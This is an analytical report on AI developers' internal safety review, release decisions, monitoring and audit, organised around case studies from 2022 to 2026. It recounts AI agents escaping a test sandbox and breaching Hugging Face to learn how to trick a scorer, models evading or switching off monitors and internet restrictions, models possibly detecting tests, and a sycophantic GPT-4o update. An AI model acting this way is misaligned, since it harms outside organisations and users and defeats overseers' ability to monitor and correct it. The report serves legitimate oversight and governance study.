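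All of this should be discounted somewhat, because Musk owns a competitor and his lawyers used Murati's and Toner's testimony to attack Altman's credibility (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)). But the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so we can't infer from the verdict whether anyone bypassed the DSB.

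Little seems to have happened within OpenAI in response. The researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored". But Toner said in her deposition that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

The companies may also have missed a warning. Early in 2023, Bing's new chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Users in India appear to have encountered similar behaviour months earlier (Fortune, 2023). It isn't clear which model they were using, but a proper review of the Indian tests could have used their complaints.

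### GPT-4o's safety tests, 2024

In July 2024 three anonymous OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May launch date, according to Ayag's summary of the story for Rappler. One of them said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and had "basically failed at the process". An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI had also arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

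These accounts are compatible, because a company can spend a lot on tests and still leave too little time to run them well or think about the results. Booking a party early proves little, since any large launch needs planning. But when the date is fixed, reviewers can report only what they find before it, and if they need another week, they have to ask to move the launch.

The employees complained about the process, but in Ayag's summary they don't say that managers ignored a danger the tests found, or identify who set the date. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI overruled its reviewers, and somewhat better evidence that it gave them too little time.

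A similar complaint surfaced in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this description was not "very fair". That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". Outsiders therefore had no system card to help them judge whether the testing had been adequate.

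### Anthropic's late evaluations

Anthropic's case from the same period involved a breach of its rules but no known danger in the model. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had used weak technique in some of the tests, as described earlier.

The missed deadline is easier to notice than the poor technique, but it matters less. A model is unlikely to become much more dangerous in three days, but poor technique can produce a score like the 44% in our example, which looks safe only because nobody tried hard enough. Anthropic responded by loosening the deadline, and there is no sign that it delayed or withdrew a model as a result.

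Outsiders learned of the lapses because Anthropic published them. The other three older cases became public through journalists, former staff or a visible failure.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

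OpenAI's unusually frank *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's decision. Before a launch, OpenAI ran safety tests and automated tests of a model's skills and behaviour. Experienced model designers also talked to the model in sessions that staff called "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

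The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the favourable results against a vague warning, and it launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

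By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That seems right, and OpenAI's account suggests why the test results deserved less trust than they got. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result, so a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well. This was a common-mode error, like the one described earlier for reviewers who share their evidence, and the testers were the only check that didn't depend on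 users' approval.

"Slightly off" is hard to act on, and a company that cancelled a launch every time a tester felt uneasy might never launch anything. But OpenAI could have held the update for a few days, asked the testers what was bothering them and written a test for it. Delaying a change to a chatbot's personality would have done little harm, and most users would never have noticed.

In its account, OpenAI uses "we" for the decision and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nor the chief executive. The SAG may not have been involved, because its job is to review risks of severe harm. At the time, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception and hallucination (confidently stating things that aren't true) were used more to track progress.

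OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and said that volunteers would try some models before release. Somebody must now explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, but OpenAI didn't specify who. When a tester's hunch conflicts with good test results, the decision will still depend on how much weight that person gives to each.

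### Claude Mythos Preview and Muse

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, mainly because of concerns about hacking. Lord Booth-Smith, a policy head at Anthropic, later told British MPs that the most immediate risk was in cybersecurity and that Mythos had been finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*).

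The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) probably didn't require Anthropic to withhold the model. The company had once committed to pausing the training of models whose capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The commitment covered training rather than the release of finished models, but the new policy gave the company more discretion in general. Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic could pause even where the policy didn't require it.

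If the decision to withhold the model was voluntary, it is evidence that Anthropic's executives can be more careful than their rules require. It also means that no rule determines when the reason for withholding the model no longer applies, so a reviewer who thought a later release premature could not argue that it broke a rule. Under the version of the policy in force by July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide on releases together. Judging from the policy, they are also the people most likely to have made this decision.

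There is even less evidence about Meta. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited safety and security concerns as the reason for delaying a Muse model. His explanation doesn't show what the reviewers found or whether they proposed the delay. Meta's framework gives the decision to "leadership" without naming anyone. At a New York City Council hearing in October, Meta representative Shane Cahill described a safety system with several layers. When asked whether the company could put numbers on the risks, he said he didn't want to be imprecise (ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026)).

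### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and further tests supported this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that experts set the model to work on a well-protected web browser, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took over the host computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also got a perfect score on a benchmark in which models must turn known flaws into working attacks. The testers thought Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown.

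The staff did the kind of checking a reviewer would want. They questioned a result that suggested danger as well as those that suggested safety, and gathered separate evidence before reaching a conclusion.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). He therefore supported the slowdown, but he may have been accepting a recommendation from the SAG, following his head of safety's advice or acting on his own view. Under OpenAI's framework, the SAG should have decided that Astra had crossed the threshold, and the leadership should then have made the release decision. *Path to Astra* uses only "we" for both steps and does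 not identify who made either decision.

Three things changed before the release:

- OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- It extended its internal monitoring for unauthorised actions to customers' use of the model with tools.
- It initially limited the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

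Astra was released on 3 September, 27 days after the first finding. How long the review delayed the release is unknown, because the planned date had never been clear.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. These results weaken one of the safeguards on which the release depended. OpenAI argued for releasing the model anyway because the results mostly came from tests that instructed it to evade monitoring, and because Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its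 predecessor.

Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether better behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring. Some may have disagreed, since Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, had campaigned inside the company to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI's launch summary describes how the company resolved the question, but not whether anyone on the SAG disagreed.

OpenAI revised the system card six days after launch. It added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. These important caveats would have been more useful on the day of release.

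Astra also shows why a delay doesn't measure the quality of a company's review. In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding its model back, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic may have been less careful, or it may already have had better safeguards.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users had authorised and for telling them accurately what it had done. Jain described a trade-off with what the company calls laziness, a tendency to give up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). A model that pushes harder to finish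 a task is presumably also more likely to overstep its instructions.

Here reviewers, or at least tests, seem to have stopped a release because of how the model behaved, not because it had crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. That fits OpenAI's promise after the sycophancy episode to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI had released a model with good user ratings and slightly worrying behaviour in the spring of 2025. It held back the autumn 2026 model, which was better at finishing tasks but worse at respecting limits than OpenAI wanted.

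Other explanations are possible. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies, and it was still dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, so another incident would have been very damaging. It was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so holding back an incremental successor probably hurt the company less than holding back Astra would have.

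Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision in public, but it's unclear who made it. Jain may have had the last word, persuaded Altman, or simply been the right person to talk to the press. OpenAI's explanations also vary a little. Tom Duff Gordon, one of its policy heads, told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and hadn't progressed enough with alignment. Refusing harmful requests and staying within a user's limits are different problems, so an outsider can't be sure which test the model failed, or by how much.

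### The cases against the four tests

The table sets the cases against the four tests. "Unclear" means that the public accounts described above leave the question open.

| Case | Learned of the danger? | Said so? | Changed the decision? | Left a record others can check? | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No, the test came before the review | OpenAI reportedly advised against the test | No | Testimony and press reports, years later | Microsoft; OpenAI's part is disputed |
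| GPT-4o, 2024 | Unclear; staff said the tests were rushed | Some staff complained to the press | No known change | Anonymous claims and a company reply | Unclear |
| Anthropic's late tests, disclosed 2024 | Found lapses in testing, no known danger | Yes | Changed the testing rules, no known release | The company's own summary | Unclear |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Partly | Yes, but vaguely | No; OpenAI withdrew the update after launch | A detailed company account | Unclear ("we") |
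| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Yes, no general release | Unclear | Probably the chief executive and the RSO |
| Muse, 2026 | Apparently | Unclear | Yes, a delay | A brief explanation | Unclear ("leadership") |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Yes, though by whom is unclear | Yes: a delay, safeguards and limited access | Test results and reasons, but no recommendation in the announcement | Unclear; Altman backed the slowdown |
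| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Yes, though by whom is unclear | Yes, no public release | Short statements, without test results | Unclear; Jain explained it |

Reviewers were best at learning of the danger in cybersecurity, where a successful attack is hard to dispute. They had more trouble with GPT-4o's flattery, which nobody had a test for. The last column is the least satisfactory. OpenAI's framework has separated the SAG's recommendation from the leadership's decision since December 2023, but the company's own announcements don't distinguish the two in any of its four cases since then.

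### Why the cases don't add up to a success rate

We can't conclude from a count of the table's third test that reviewers used to lose and now win, because the public cases are a skewed sample. Companies announce the objections they upheld, while former staff, leakers and litigants disclose the ones the company overruled. Routine reviews rarely become public.

Suppose reviewers raise ten objections at each of two developers. The first developer upholds eight and overrules two. It announces only two of the eight it upheld, and former staff reveal both of the ones it overruled. The second developer upholds two and overrules eight. It announces both of the ones it upheld, and former staff reveal two of the ones it overruled. In each case the public hears about two upheld objections and two overruled ones, although the first developer upheld four times as many.

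More generally, if a company upholds a share u of objections, an upheld objection becomes public with probability p, and an overruled one with probability q, the share of upheld objections among the public cases will be

u × p / (u × p + (1 − u) × q)

Both developers in the example come out at 50%. We can learn almost nothing about u from the public cases without an estimate of p and q, which probably differ a lot between companies. OpenAI accounts for five of the eight cases. That may be because it has had more problems, but a lawsuit also put its former staff under oath, and many of the people who left were willing to talk. Google DeepMind doesn't appear in the table, and its councils might have blocked several models or none.

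Companies have an obvious reason to publicize cases in which they upheld an internal objection. Duff Gordon told MPs that the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was evidence that OpenAI takes safety "really seriously". It is some evidence, but OpenAI chose the example and could have cited it whether it had overruled one other objection that year or twenty. However, the Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI did.

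At the New York hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to commit under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders whom the company hadn't picked. OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, answered that the company wouldn't release models it didn't consider safe, and that it had delayed launches before and would do so again. According to ABC Color, she also conceded that voluntary commitments weren't enough. Unlike Menin's proposal, Dwyer's answer would allow the release of a model that had failed a test if an executive judged it safe. Someone at OpenAI made that kind of judgement in April 2025 despite testers' doubts.

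Differences in when cases become public also distort the picture. OpenAI announced Astra's delay within weeks of the first finding, but Campbell testified about the Indian test more than three years after it happened. If overruled objections usually take that long to surface, the most recent years will always look better than they were. Some reviewers may well have lost arguments in 2026 that the public will not hear about until 2029, so some or even all of the apparent improvement since 2022 could be due to delayed disclosure.

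Routine reviews are the largest gap in the public record. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, and the April 2025 update attracted attention because it went wrong. In other launches, testers may have raised a concern that the team resolved the same afternoon. Review ought to work this way most of the time, but neither a company nor a disgruntled employee would bother to publicise it.

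Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, said that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). A developer could partly meet this standard by logging every written objection to a release when someone makes it, and publishing each year how many there were and how many led to a change. Publishing these numbers wouldn't reveal any secrets, but managers might discourage people from putting objections in writing, so someone outside management would have to compare the log with what reviewers remember.

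## Does internal review cover training and testing as well as release?

Until the summer of 2026, internal review covered training and testing only in part. Developers had designed most of it around a model's release to people outside the company, but a model can do damage during development. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a reviewer who waited for a release decision would not have examined it.

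### What the frameworks required before release

OpenAI's 2025 framework required adequate safeguards before release for models at the High threshold, and also during development for models at the Critical threshold.

The gap was a little narrower than this suggests. At High, OpenAI also required security controls while it was developing the model. If the model was that good at hacking, OpenAI wanted safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before any "large-scale internal deployment". It explained that a model able to get past monitoring and sandboxes (sealed computing environments for running untrusted software) could leave the company unable to track its other risks. OpenAI had described this kind of accident fifteen months before it happened.

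Whether that rule applied to the July tests is a matter of interpretation. The tests involved tens of thousands of agents, according to METR and Redwood Research's inquiry report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). That is large by most standards, but it isn't obvious that a test counts as a deployment.

OpenAI could also apply the full process to unreleased models. It could do this for internal agents that were a substantial advance, or for a version picked partway through training if it expected a severe risk during development. Both provisions depend on somebody recognising the danger in advance. The OpenAI framework of May 2026 added little, as it covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

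On paper, Anthropic's coverage is wider, because its Risk Reports on deployed models don't have to wait for a launch, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on training as well as release. But a prototype that only a few researchers use may not count as deployed, and it could change a lot between reports.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required an approved safety case only before general release. In September 2025 the company extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. It isn't clear that a short hacking test would have required such a review.

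In three early policies that METR compared for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically planned to test their models during training as well as before and after release, and all three policies included conditions for halting development. Under these provisions, tests are a way to find danger, but running them can also be dangerous. OpenAI's framework called for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to find out what an attacker could get from it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) needs such evidence to judge a model properly, so staff have to run the model in its least restrained form.

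### The July test

OpenAI described the breach in a technical report on 26 August 2026. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on the prototype, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

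The agents used this server to leave messages for one another, and later found a flaw in it that let them reach the internet. They got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, using login details that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own software. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce passing answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it.

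A reviewer who had examined the test beforehand could have asked about the tasks. The test included 198 that no model has solved, and the people who built ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them wouldn't have been simple, because a task that nobody has solved may just be very hard. But a reviewer might well have worried about giving persistent agents a lot of time to work on tasks that they had no honest way to solve.

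The behaviour had also started before the test. When OpenAI went back over its training records, it found that agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment they weren't supposed to use, especially when their normal tools didn't work. Some had been rewarded for it, which can teach a model to do it more. Reviewers could have discovered this only by reading what the agents did during training, not by checking the finished model's test scores. OpenAI did most of that reading after the breach.

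### Who saw the warnings

OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The table follows its account.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board; agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | None reported |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | On-call response staff, who traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | Advised that the test didn't have to stop |
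| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the package server | Incident responders | Took the server offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | Unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Security responders | Stopped the tests, linked them to the breach and told Hugging Face |

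OpenAI linked its agents to the breach nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. The on-call staff had the most useful warning two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't explained why the staff let the test continue. One plausible reason is that scanning a network looks like a normal part of a hacking test.

On 5 July the responders acted quickly, but they treated the problem as a server fault. They closed the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the maker of the server software, without establishing why the agents kept looking for ways out. Within about a day of restarting, the agents had found another.

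According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. This is the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described. The people closest to the evidence concluded that the test could go on, and their superiors seem to have received that conclusion without the worrying detail. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the monitoring systems also failed to alert the researchers running the test.

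The New York Times reported that two employees had warned about poor monitoring, and executives may also have received that warning. If so, they had some of the information, but it did not persuade them.

Almost everything in the table relies on OpenAI's own statements. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and thought, but OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, lists questions the investigators couldn't examine, including how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said it hadn't redacted anything important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from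 inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing decisions.

### Who approved the test?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether internal review covered the tests. The company called them "routine" and hasn't said who approved the setup, who agreed to restart it on 7 July, or whether either decision needed anyone's approval. It also didn't disclose the instructions its researchers gave the agents, and didn't respond when Forlini asked about them.

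OpenAI's account mentions the SAG only in describing what happened after the event. The company says its investigation and fixes went through its established safety governance, and mentions both the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). There is no sign that either group saw the test plan or any of the warnings before 20 July. They may have, but OpenAI was defending its safety process and would have had good reason to say so.

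The people who could have stopped the test were therefore on-call security staff, several levels below the SAG. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause an activity and who may approve resuming it, which suggests that these rights weren't clear enough in July. The decision probably never went above the operations staff, so an organisation chart with the SAG, the chief executive and the board on it shows little about how it was made.

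### Anthropic's test incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real organisations during tests. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anadolu Agency reported three breaches, which occurred in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. In one case, harmful software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

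OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get through barriers that the company thought were sound. The word "misconfigured" suggests that Anthropic's barriers weren't properly in place. A second person with a checklist can catch that kind of mistake with little effort, but even a diligent reviewer could miss an unknown flaw in somebody else's software. Anthropic's incidents are more embarrassing in that respect, although OpenAI's did more damage.

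Both companies were also slow. At least one of Anthropic's incidents took about three months to become public, and OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it.

Meta has since said that its models hacked real systems in testing too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least check the company's own investigation (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). With such a log, the OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May and the staff who found it again in June could have discovered they were looking at the same thing.

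### Pauses and monitoring

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let the work resume in stages. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept the largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller runs to see how the models behaved. These pauses overlapped with the slowdown over Astra's hacking ability. Axios thought that slowdown might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its own model for such a reason.

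OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. OpenAI says it put new safety and security requirements in place first. It hasn't said who wrote them or who checked that the run met them, so the pause had the same weakness as the test, in that outsiders don't know who at OpenAI made the decision.

Monitoring has probably changed the most. Before the breach, OpenAI's systems for reading models' reasoning didn't cover all the training and testing in which models used tools. They now have to cover all such work for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. That is a substantial increase, and it gives the company a lasting reason to narrow the coverage later. OpenAI also says the new system would have alerted its security team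 more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes also shifts the burden of proof. In June, someone apparently needed a positive reason to stop the test. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that pausing a test wastes $50,000 of computing time and an escape that nobody stops does $10 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape is above 0.5%. The chance is surely well above that when a responder has just found agents using a forbidden message board to move through the network.

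OpenAI built another test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding tempting ways to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, and Astra attempted them in none. This is encouraging, but a model could have learned to recognise such traps, and OpenAI warns in its system card that readers should consider signs that Astra can tell when it is being tested.

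The new controls haven't ended the problem. In late September OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI found these cases and stopped work over one of them, which is some evidence that its staff now respond faster. The cases also mean that a safety review can't assume the monitoring works.

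### Growth, a shared problem or too much confidence?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has tested these allegations.

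Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). The best evidence for foreseeability is OpenAI's own timeline. By 5 July its staff knew that agents had taken control of a server, and the tests were running again two days later. But OpenAI had first closed the routes it knew about, so it may have mistakenly believed it had solved the problem. The timeline is weaker evidence about motives, because a company with no interest in growth could also have misread a warning from a hacking test.

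OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to its detailed technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his claim that the challenge is shared, but they don't show that OpenAI handled its own warnings reasonably, because the laboratories could all be careless. His point about the reports and safeguards is partly fair. OpenAI published a good deal that embarrassed it, but Bonta's office says the company still hasn't answered detailed questions about other incidents. If the case goes ahead, it may reveal who approved the test.

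David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, offers a different explanation. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic, which Mint quotes at length. He thinks the company's approach to safety starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", an attitude that comes naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. He objects more to relying on trial and error than to missing rules. He wants AI companies to draw more on safety experts from other fields. He also thinks that before they build significantly more capable models, they need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is looking.

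Robinson's account fits the events of early July fairly well. The responders found a fault, fixed it and carried on, as good engineers normally do. This method is sensible when mistakes are small and reversible, and every safety field has learned from accidents. It works badly when the system being tested is searching for the next fault and can do serious harm once it finds one. OpenAI's long list of repairs after the breach could be another example of this method, except for the rule about pausing when in doubt.

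His essay is one person's view, and someone who works on safety reports may not see the security operation up close. But he was well placed to see how much time the company left for careful work between launches. OpenAI responded that it is working with more outside evaluators, monitoring models earlier in training, and pausing training or holding back models when it needs to slow down. It had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example. Robinson and Bonta could both be right, since it is convenient to be optimistic under commercial pressure.

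### A safety case before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI itself proposed a safety case before certain frontier training runs continue, which is closer to what Robinson wants. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases. In AI, the idea of applying them before deployment dates back to at least 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning.

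A case for the July test might have rested on three claims:

1. The agents can't reach the internet.
2. If they do, staff will notice quickly.
3. Whoever notices can stop the test.

The package server was a weak point in the first claim, because agents had already used it to get out in May. The June decision should have cast doubt on the third claim. Before restarting after 5 July, the authors would have had to rewrite the case and explain why agents that had just taken over a server wouldn't do it again.

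A safety case might still have been wrong. The agents escaped on 8 July through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about, and the people writing the case could have said in good faith that they had fixed the hole. A reviewer in a hurry would probably have accepted that. The quality of a safety case depends on the person challenging it, who needs the logs, enough skill to question them and enough time to try breaking out of the sandbox.

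A model also changes as it trains, so a safety case may be out of date within days if the agents pick up a new behavior. Somebody has to decide which changes require a new case. OpenAI's plan to set thresholds for intervening during training would help. For example, it could require a new review whenever attempts to leave the sandbox rise above a set rate.

OpenAI hasn't clearly settled who would review these cases. Its November process doesn't specify which determinations go to the SAG, and it gives the SSC only oversight. The SAG is the obvious candidate, but its members are senior staff with other jobs, and they can't examine every run at a company that trains and tests models continuously. The SAG would probably have to approve the general conditions and leave individual runs to full-time reviewers with the power to stop them. Those reviewers shouldn't report to the head of the team whose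 run they are judging.

The November process also holds its first review when a model moves from research to internal use. The prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was a research model that only a few staff used, so it might never have reached that review.

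## How can boards, outside assessors and the law check internal review?

If a model doesn't get a review it should have had, the reviewers may never find out, so someone else has to check that the process works. Internal auditors can do this for the board. Outside assessors can do it for the public, as far as the company gives them access and lets them publish. The law can require a company to keep records and protect staff, and can punish it for lying.

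### What an internal auditor would examine

Testers check whether a model can break into a computer, while internal auditors check whether the company would know if it could, and who would be told. For the model that solved 44% of the hacking challenges, an auditor would check whether the company has a standard for how hard testers must try, whether this team met it, and whether the tester's doubts reached the person who made the decision. The auditor wouldn't normally run the challenges again.

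Overruled recommendations are a good place for an auditor to start. At OpenAI, an auditor could list every release in the past year and compare the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) recommendation with what the leadership did. Where the two differ, the auditor would look for a written reason and for proof that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was told. OpenAI's framework requires neither, so the auditor might find that everyone had followed the rules but the directors didn't know the SAG had been overruled. Auditors can report that as a fault in the rules, because their job includes judging whether the rules are adequate.

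The auditor should also pick warnings at random from test logs and staff messages and trace each one upwards, because the SAG's own files would show only the warnings that reached it. If one warning in ten is lost on the way, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one lost warning. This method can't find a danger that nobody noticed or wrote down.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible audits into three levels. Audits of the model check, for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves. Audits of the surrounding systems cover access controls, monitoring and incident response. Audits of governance cover board oversight, release conditions and the power to override them.

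The paper rates audits of the model as the most direct check on danger, but also as the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release. Their results go out of date quickly as people find new ways to get around safeguards. Governance audits are cheap by comparison, and the paper expects their findings to last because governance structures rarely change. That seems optimistic for AI developers. Anthropic revised its policy and OpenAI reorganised its safety teams so often in 2026 that a governance audit of either company could have been out of date within months.

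Timing is a problem at every level. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would arrive after three had been released. They also consider quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits. The simplest check is whether each release has a recommendation, a decision and a reason on file, and a company could probably automate it and run it every week.

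### Schuett's case and the limits he concedes

Schuett argued that internal audit could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and give whistleblowers someone to contact. The contact for whistleblowers is important because a chief auditor reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, and, unlike Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, has no part in the decisions that staff might want to report.

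Studies cited by Schuett associate internal audit with stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and none of this evidence comes from companies building the most advanced AI models.

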